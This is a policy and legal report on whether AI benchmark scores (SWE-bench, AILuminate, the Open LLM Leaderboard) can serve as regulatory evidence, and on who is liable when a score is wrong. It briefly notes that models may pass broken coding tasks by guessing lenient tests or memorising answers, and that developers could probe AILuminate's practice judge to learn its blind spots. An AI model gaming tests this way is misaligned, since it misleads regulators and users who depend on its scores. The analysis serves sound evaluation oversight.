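OpenAI published its audit 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents identified 200 as broken, with a researcher making the final decision, while human engineers, five to a task,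 identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

But some "broken" tasks can still be passed. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of all the tasks was that the tests were too lenient. The other broken tasks, 24.7% of the total, had faults that should make them harder to pass, yet the best model passed 80.3%. Those two figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of the tasks had such a fault and the model still passed them. It may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the answer, or the engineers may have been too strict.

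OpenAI has been candid about these problems, including its own mistaken recommendation. But its models compete on both benchmarks, and it decided what to audit and when. Few university groups could afford such audits. The 2024 review alone required 5,097 judgements. If each took half an hour and engineers earned $100 an hour (both are guesses), the review would have cost about $255,000. On the same assumptions, the human reviews in the 2026 audits would have cost at least $41,000 for Verified and $72,000 for Pro.

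A file from 2025 that cites a score on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence little more than a year later, because the benchmark's maker now advises against using it. The score may still be an accurate record of the test result, and the provider can recover some of its value if it kept the result for each task. For example, if its model passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones, removing those 82 changes the score from 80% to 91% (380 out of 418). This doesn't correct for contamination. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for the EU includes 50 of these tasks, of which about eight would be faulty if the selection were typical.

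### AILuminate: stability through membership

MLCommons grew out of a community that measured the speed of AI hardware and software. It is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for business associations, which members' fees normally fund. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate* that its board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Volunteers led the eight teams that developed the benchmark, and contractors made most of the decisions about business and infrastructure. MLCommons doesn't appear to have published what AILuminate costs to run.

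AILuminate version 1.0 tests how well a chatbot resists requests for harmful or illegal content in 12 categories. Five cover violent crime, non-violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other seven cover self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, misuse of intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as medicine or law.

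The chatbot gets one prompt at a time and gives one answer, so the test can't show whether a user could gradually talk it into something harmful. MLCommons trained several AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the guidelines, and people check a small share of the answers. The chatbot then gets an overall grade and a grade for each category, on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent.

AILuminate's grades are relative. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that version 1.0 compares a chatbot's violations with those of several reference models, chosen from the best open models with up to 15 billion parameters. If the reference models gave a bad answer to 2% of prompts and a company's chatbot to 1%, the chatbot would look good. If a later version used reference models that failed on only 0.5%, the same chatbot would look bad. A regulator who wants to know whether 1% is acceptable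 needs the percentage as well as the grade.

MLCommons has over 24,000 prompts for each language. It keeps some hidden for the official test and gives others to developers for practice, which makes contamination much less likely than with SWE-bench. But MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe an online practice test that uses the same private software for judging answers as the official one. A developer who practises often enough could learn what that software fails to detect without seeing a hidden prompt.

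The guidelines have the clearest citation rules of the three projects. Anyone who quotes a grade must state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested, and the date they looked up the result. They may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language. A similar rule would have prevented much of the confusion over the Open LLM Leaderboard.

A less helpful rule in the MLCommons guidelines prohibits anyone from publishing unofficial results, including results from the practice tests. An academic who ran the practice prompts and found that a chatbot deserved a worse grade could not publish the finding. A developer may share its own practice results internally if it marks them as unofficial, but the guidelines don't specify whether it may send them to a regulator.

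AILuminate version 1.1, released in February 2025, added French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). MLCommons has since been working on Chinese and Hindi, and on a draft test of resistance to "jailbreaks", attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It argued that AI management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 prescribe procedures but not the measurements that would show whether a model's risk is acceptable. The programme is supposed to offer practice and official testing as a service, and a simple risk label for buyers. MLCommons was still designing it then, so no one could yet ask for a certificate. Such a label could suit EU procurement law better than a leaderboard rank does, though Google might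 have to explain its influence over the label's requirements if it bid for a contract.

### Is company influence the price of stability?

The version 1.0 paper's main authors include staff from NVIDIA, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm. Several of these companies make models that the benchmark could grade. One of the three chairs works at Google, and the other two are academics. One of the academics, Joaquin Vanschoren, also proposed safety tests for classifying systemic-risk models in the EU.

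A member could benefit without changing any grades, by arguing against testing for a hazard that its models handle badly or for reference models that are easy to beat. The working group was open to everyone, so outsiders could speak, but it decided by consensus, which can give a large company something close to a veto. There is no evidence that any member has used its position this way.

Companies also influence the alternatives. Hugging Face could close its leaderboard at any time, and OpenAI's audits have largely determined how people view SWE-bench. In an association, competing companies can at least monitor each other, and the project can survive the loss of one of them. Stability probably requires some industry influence for now, but regulators can negotiate how much. They could refuse to rely on a grade unless the association publishes what each member pays, bars a tested company's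 staff from decisions about hidden prompts and grade boundaries, and lets outsiders publish their own results.

In five years, an AILuminate grade that follows the citation rules will still be easy to interpret but harder to check. Outsiders can't see the hidden prompts or the private judging software, and the guidelines don't commit MLCommons to keeping old grades online. A provider should save a copy of the official result on the day it cites it.

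### Requirements for regulated use

If regulators want to rely on a public benchmark for years, its operator has to offer more than a website and good intentions.

| Requirement | Open LLM Leaderboard | SWE-bench Verified | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen versions | Yes, with separate results for the two versions | Yes, a fixed set of 500 tasks | Yes, by version and language |
| Change log | Partly, in blog posts | Partly, in OpenAI's posts | Partly, through version numbers |
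| Correction procedure | Informal: users complained and staff reran the models | None evident: OpenAI publicised the faults and stopped reporting scores | The citation rules contain no procedure for appeals |
| Archive | Yes, but with no guaranteed lifetime | Tasks are public, but a score is of limited use without results for each task | Public results, but no promise to keep them |
| Secure test storage | No, most questions were public | No, descriptions and repairs are public | Yes, for hidden prompts |
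| Successor | Community Evals, which has no central testing | SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI no longer recommends | New versions from the same organisation |

Freezing a version takes little upkeep. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, never removes a model's scores. It freezes them under the version that produced them and marks those whose model is no longer available. By default, visitors see only results for models from the past 12 months.

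When an operator corrects a score, it should publish both the wrong score and the right one, with dates, and warn anyone who has registered as a user of the result. It must also distinguish corrections from improvements. Hugging Face made a correction when it repaired maths marking that had produced wrong scores. Its switch to harder benchmarks was an improvement, and the old scores remained correct results on an easier test. A file that cites a corrected score needs amending, while one that cites an older version may only need an explanation.

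As with NIST's AITE, secure storage makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. An operator with hidden questions could let independent reviewers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, then publish them all when it retires that version of the test and it no longer matters if developers train on them.

A successor is most useful if it runs alongside the old benchmark for a while. If the operator ran a few dozen models on both, a regulator could see how old scores relate to new ones. Abrupt changes like the one in March 2025 don't allow this comparison.

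### Who should pay?

Governments have mostly funded their own tests, such as NIST's AITE, but some public money also helps volunteers indirectly. Community Evals, for example, bases its format for describing tests on Inspect, the British government software that COMPL-AI also uses. Inspect is sensible for a government to fund because many leaderboards can use it and it gives officials no say over who ranks first. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of institutions, is working on another shared resource, a common format for recording results from papers, leaderboards and test logs.

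Larger proposals include the independent clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh want, and non-profit evaluators with several funders. A smaller option is to leave the rankings to volunteers and pay for the work they can't easily do. On the assumptions above, having three engineers check every task in a 500-task benchmark would cost about $75,000. A regulator could afford that every year for the few benchmarks that appear most often in compliance files, and a national library or university could keep the archive.

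Public grants run out, and a government that funds a leaderboard might be tempted to protect a national company from a bad result. A contract for at least five years, with a separate body choosing the auditors, would reduce both risks. Regulators could also charge providers a small fee for each benchmark they cite and pay it into a common fund, so that no operator depended on a particular company.

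The archived Open LLM Leaderboard can still provide comparative evidence about older open models if both scores come from the same version. Maths scores from the second version must also date from after the correction. SWE-bench Verified is now suitable mainly for screening. A very low score is still a reason to look more closely at a model. An AILuminate grade can be supporting evidence that a chatbot refuses harmful requests in the language tested, and comparative evidence between chatbots graded on the same version. None of the three is conclusive, and MLCommons warns that no evaluation can guarantee safety. A provider that cites any of them should keep its own record of the version number, date and detailed results, since nobody else has promised to keep them for five years.

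## Who is liable when a score is wrong

Hugging Face's leaderboard showed faulty maths scores for up to eight months, apparently without hurting anyone, but a similar mistake could do more damage. Suppose that in 2028 a company sells software that helps ambulance services decide how urgent an emergency call is, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The software runs on another developer's language model. In its technical file, the company cites the model's second place on a volunteer-run leaderboard for medical knowledge.

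Because of a fault, the leaderboard's marking program credits the model with 910 correct answers out of 1,000 instead of 740. The model's true rank is nineteenth. One night the software rates a heart attack as non-urgent. The ambulance arrives 50 minutes late, and the patient suffers permanent heart damage. The patient wants compensation, a national authority wants an explanation, and the company would like to blame the volunteers.

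### The provider's fines

As the provider, the company remains responsible for showing that its software is accurate, whoever produced the evidence. Article 99 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching a provider's duties. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a conformity assessment body can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower one.

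The model's developer could be in trouble too if it cited the same score to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, providers of general-purpose models face up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for breaking the rules and for supplying misleading information. Article 101 has no lower limit for small companies, so they could face far larger fines than small makers of high-risk systems:

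| Breach | Maximum fine with €20 million turnover | Maximum fine with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system breaches its duties | €600,000 | €300 million |
| Provider of a high-risk system gives misleading information in reply to a request | €200,000 | €100 million |
| Provider of a general-purpose model does either | €15 million | €300 million |

The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a small developer is unlikely to pay the maximum for one bad citation.

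Citing a wrong rank may not be misleading, since "The leaderboard listed this model second on 3 March 2028" is true even if the leaderboard was mistaken. But a provider that writes "Our software is accurate because its model ranks second" is misleading readers, even if the rank is right. The provider's state of mind also matters. Article 101 applies only to intentional or negligent conduct, while Article 99 makes intent and negligence factors in deciding whether to fine and how much. A company that copied the score in good faith is in a fairly strong position, unless the maintainers had published a correction that it failed to check for.

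Good faith would not excuse a failure to test the ambulance software itself, which is a separate breach.

Volunteers who only publish a ranking face no fine under Article 99, because it covers only notified bodies and "operators". The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors.

### The patient's claim against the company

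The patient can use the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Member states must write it into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and that five countries had made no known public progress.

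The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that the injury occurred, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. The AI Act's accuracy requirement is arguably such a rule, so it would help the patient if the technical file gave a leaderboard rank where it should report the company's own test results. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

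The company cannot reduce its liability by blaming the volunteers, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The company could argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though some countries restrict this defence. The defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the company believed, and a few hundred recorded emergency calls would probably have revealed the problem. A contract cannot limit the company's liability to the patient either.

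Citing the rank in advertising may even make a company more likely to be held liable. Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety the public is entitled to expect, and they consider several factors, including how the product is presented. A slogan like "Powered by the world's second-best medical model" encourages people to expect a lot from the product.

The model is a component of the software, so the patient may also have a claim against the model's developer if the model was defective.

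A job applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected would have no claim under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so the applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### The patient's claim against the volunteers

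The directive gives the patient little hope of compensation from the maintainers, for two reasons. The first is that a score is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. A wrong leaderboard score is much closer to a newspaper article containing bad advice than to a faulty pacemaker. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an article under the old rules in *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021), after a reader was injured by following an Austrian newspaper's inaccurate health advice about using a plant. The court held that the article was not a defective product, so the publisher wasn't liable without fault.

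Second, the marking program is software and could in principle be a product, but the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into something it sells, the manufacturer, not the volunteers, is liable for the defect. The exemption doesn't apply if the volunteers charge for the software, or supply it in return for personal data that they use for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

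Sponsorship is less clear, because the liability directive's recital on free software doesn't mention it. Under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, money from manufacturers does not in itself make free software commercial, as quoted in GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024). A court might well take the same approach under the directive, but a group with a large sponsor shouldn't count on it.

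### Carelessness and "no warranty"

The directive leaves fault-based claims to national law, and these are the main legal risk for volunteers. Many publish their code under a licence that offers it "as is", without warranty, which helps against people who use the code. It helps less against people who never accepted the licence, such as the patient or someone who only read the ranking on a website. A notice beside the scores, telling readers not to rely on them for safety decisions, would be more useful.

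Under English law, a person who takes responsibility for a statement but makes it carelessly can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it. The judges accepted this rule in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), where an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave one of the agency's clients a favourable credit reference. But the agency lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the judges refused to make a company's auditors liable to investors who had used the published accounts to buy shares. Volunteers who publish a free ranking for anyone to read, with a clear disclaimer, seem even less likely to be liable.

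French law starts from the broader principle that whoever causes damage through fault must repair it. A claimant would still have to show that the leaderboard's error caused the loss. The claim would fail if the ambulance company would have chosen the same model even in nineteenth place because it was cheap, or if the mistake came from the company's own instructions to the model.

| Operator | Probable exposure |
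|---|---|
| Unpaid group with a free ranking and a clear disclaimer | Low, but not zero |
| Same group after it ignores detailed proof of an error | Higher, particularly where the law has a broad rule on fault |
| Company that sells a provider a test report | Liable to the customer under the contract, within any valid limits |
| Body with an official role in certifying products | Potentially liable to injured users too, depending on national law |

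### The breast implant certifier

The risk in the last row arose in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports, carried out 13 inspections between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that nearly a million implants were sold and that there were about 400,000 victims. Because PIP was insolvent, many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

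One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland in Germany. Her lawyers argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court added that certifiers are meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

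The French courts took longer to settle the matter. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld rulings against the certifier, TÜV. The court admitted claims from 13,456 women and turned away 6,205 whose documents didn't show that they had the certified model, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). A Paris court also found against TÜV that May, though only for the period from September 2006. TÜV's lawyer objected in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* that this contradicted a January ruling from Versailles.

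France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled on these cases in May 2023. In the Aix case, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. PIP bought no approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants. The auditors should have noticed the discrepancy, because they had checked the purchasing department, where the records of approved gel were genuine. A surprise visit, or one question to the gel's supplier, would have exposed the fraud.

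But the highest court annulled most of the rest of the Aix ruling because the ruling contradicted itself about dates. The Aix judges had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP's fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The highest court sent that part of the case to Lyon. It also annulled the Paris court's time limit and the Versailles ruling, which had rejected the claims of more than 200 women living in Sweden. Two more decisions in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025).

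The PIP case is only partly comparable to a leaderboard. PIP needed the certificate to sell its implants, whereas nobody needs a rank to sell ambulance software. TÜV Rheinland was paid for its work, had a contract and could enter the factory. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reports that the court also described close ties between TÜV's French subsidiary and PIP that mixed auditing with financial dealings. Unpaid volunteers who have never seen the ambulance software have neither that conflict of interest nor that access to the product.

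The importance of warnings does carry over. If a user posts proof that the marking program accepts wrong answers and the maintainers leave the scores up for a year, the maintainers look a little more like auditors who overlooked the missing gel. The ruling may also matter for other private checks, and *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, includes private standards and certification in its analysis of the ruling. A leaderboard operator that agreed to certify products for a fee would lose much of the protection it now gets from not acting as a certifier.

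### Credit ratings and the day the market froze

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. US regulators wrote the agencies' ratings into financial rules. For instance, some issuers of asset-backed securities (bonds backed by loans such as car loans) could use a quicker route to market if the bonds were rated highly enough. After the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that failed in the 2008 crisis, Congress told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed ending the use of ratings for the quicker route (SEC, 2010) and did so in 2014. Ratings remain in some other US rules, such as those for insurers.

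Congress also tried to make credit rating agencies liable. Experts who agree to be quoted in the official documents for a public sale of securities can be liable for material errors, but a rule had exempted the main rating agencies. Chapman's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act removed the exemption, so an issuer that wanted to include a rating needed the agency's consent, and giving it exposed the agency to lawsuits.

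The agencies refused. Another rule required issuers to disclose the rating if a sale of asset-backed securities depended on it, so the public market froze on 22 July 2010, the day the change took effect (Hamilton, 2011). A $1.08 billion sale by Ford's finance company stalled after four agencies withdrew their ratings from offering documents. It went ahead once the SEC's staff let issuers omit ratings for six months, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The staff dealt with the same request again that November in the SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010). The relief was still in place more than eleven years later, when ten organisations and individuals called for its reversal in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

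Massachusetts attorney general Martha Coakley thought the SEC had given in too easily. In a letter, she called a duty of competence for rating agencies "a good thing" and said the SEC was undermining Congress. According to Hamilton, she also argued that the SEC could have recognised new agencies willing to accept liability. That might have worked eventually, but it would not have saved Ford's sale that week.

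Since 2013, EU law has allowed investors and issuers to claim damages from a credit rating agency that breaks certain regulatory duties. The breach must be intentional or grossly negligent, and it must have affected the rating. Investors must also show that they took due care in relying on the rating.

Unlike volunteer maintainers, rating agencies are profitable, usually take fees from the companies they rate, and must register with a regulator in the EU. No rule requires anyone to disclose an AI leaderboard rank. If a law did, and a later law made the maintainers liable for their ranks, they could stop publishing even more easily than the agencies did, because they have no income to lose. Providers would then have a legal duty they couldn't fulfil.

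### When the low-ranked company sues

Maintainers can also face legal claims over correct scores. A developer ranked fortieth might allege that the test is faulty and has damaged its sales. The volunteers may have a good defence, but they need a lawyer to present it.

The marketing company e360 Insight sued the anti-spam group Spamhaus in Illinois in 2006 for listing it as a spammer, and won more than $11 million when Spamhaus stopped defending the case. A higher court threw out that award, and in 2011 it cut the final damages to three dollars. A small leaderboard might remove a score after the first letter of complaint rather than face a five-year lawsuit, and its readers would not know that the score had been removed.

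Oracle and other database makers have long used their licences to prohibit customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, which lets the companies block bad results. Programmers call these terms "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests had made Oracle's database look slow. Courts don't always accept such terms. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a licence notice that restricted reviews and benchmark results, because the notice was deceptive. MLCommons, a benchmark maker rather than a company under test, also bans the publication of unofficial results from its AILuminate benchmark.

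For AI models, a ban of this kind would do more harm than most errors by volunteers. If low-ranked developers could block publication of their scores, the remaining scores would be misleading as a group, even though each one was accurate.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against certain researchers who follow its rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader promise, under which AI companies would neither sue researchers who test models in good faith nor suspend their accounts. A 2024 EU directive against abusive lawsuits lets courts quickly dismiss clearly unfounded claims against people who speak out on public matters, but only in civil cases with a cross-border element.

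These protections rightly depend on good faith. A rival company that rigs a test shouldn't be able to claim them. To qualify, an evaluator should have to publish its method, disclose who pays it, and correct proven errors within a fixed time.

### Who should pay for mistakes

The argument for making maintainers liable is that they control the marking program and can fix it. Without legal risk, they might leave a known error unfixed because nobody has time, while people continue to rely on the score. Coakley's point about competence applies to them too, at least once they invite regulators to use their results.

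The argument against liability is stronger for unpaid groups. They gain nothing from a correct score, so even a small chance of a ruinous claim is a reason to quit. The careful ones would probably quit first, because they would read the legal advice. The ambulance company should bear most of the liability because it earns money from its product, can buy insurance, and is the only one that can test the finished software.

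A reasonable rule would make volunteers liable for deliberate falsehoods and for ignoring clear proof of a serious error, but not for honest mistakes. This is close to the EU's standard for credit rating agencies. An operator that sells test reports or accepts an official role should also be liable for ordinary carelessness, and should include the cost of insurance in its fee.

Under the present rules, the ambulance company can safely use the rank as screening evidence, because an error would only lead it to test the wrong model first. It can use the score as supporting or comparative evidence if it reruns the benchmark, checks the marking and accepts responsibility for the result in writing, since it will bear the consequences anyway. A volunteer ranking can't be conclusive evidence of the software's accuracy, and a provider that relies on it as conclusive will find it very hard to make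 the volunteers share the cost of an error.
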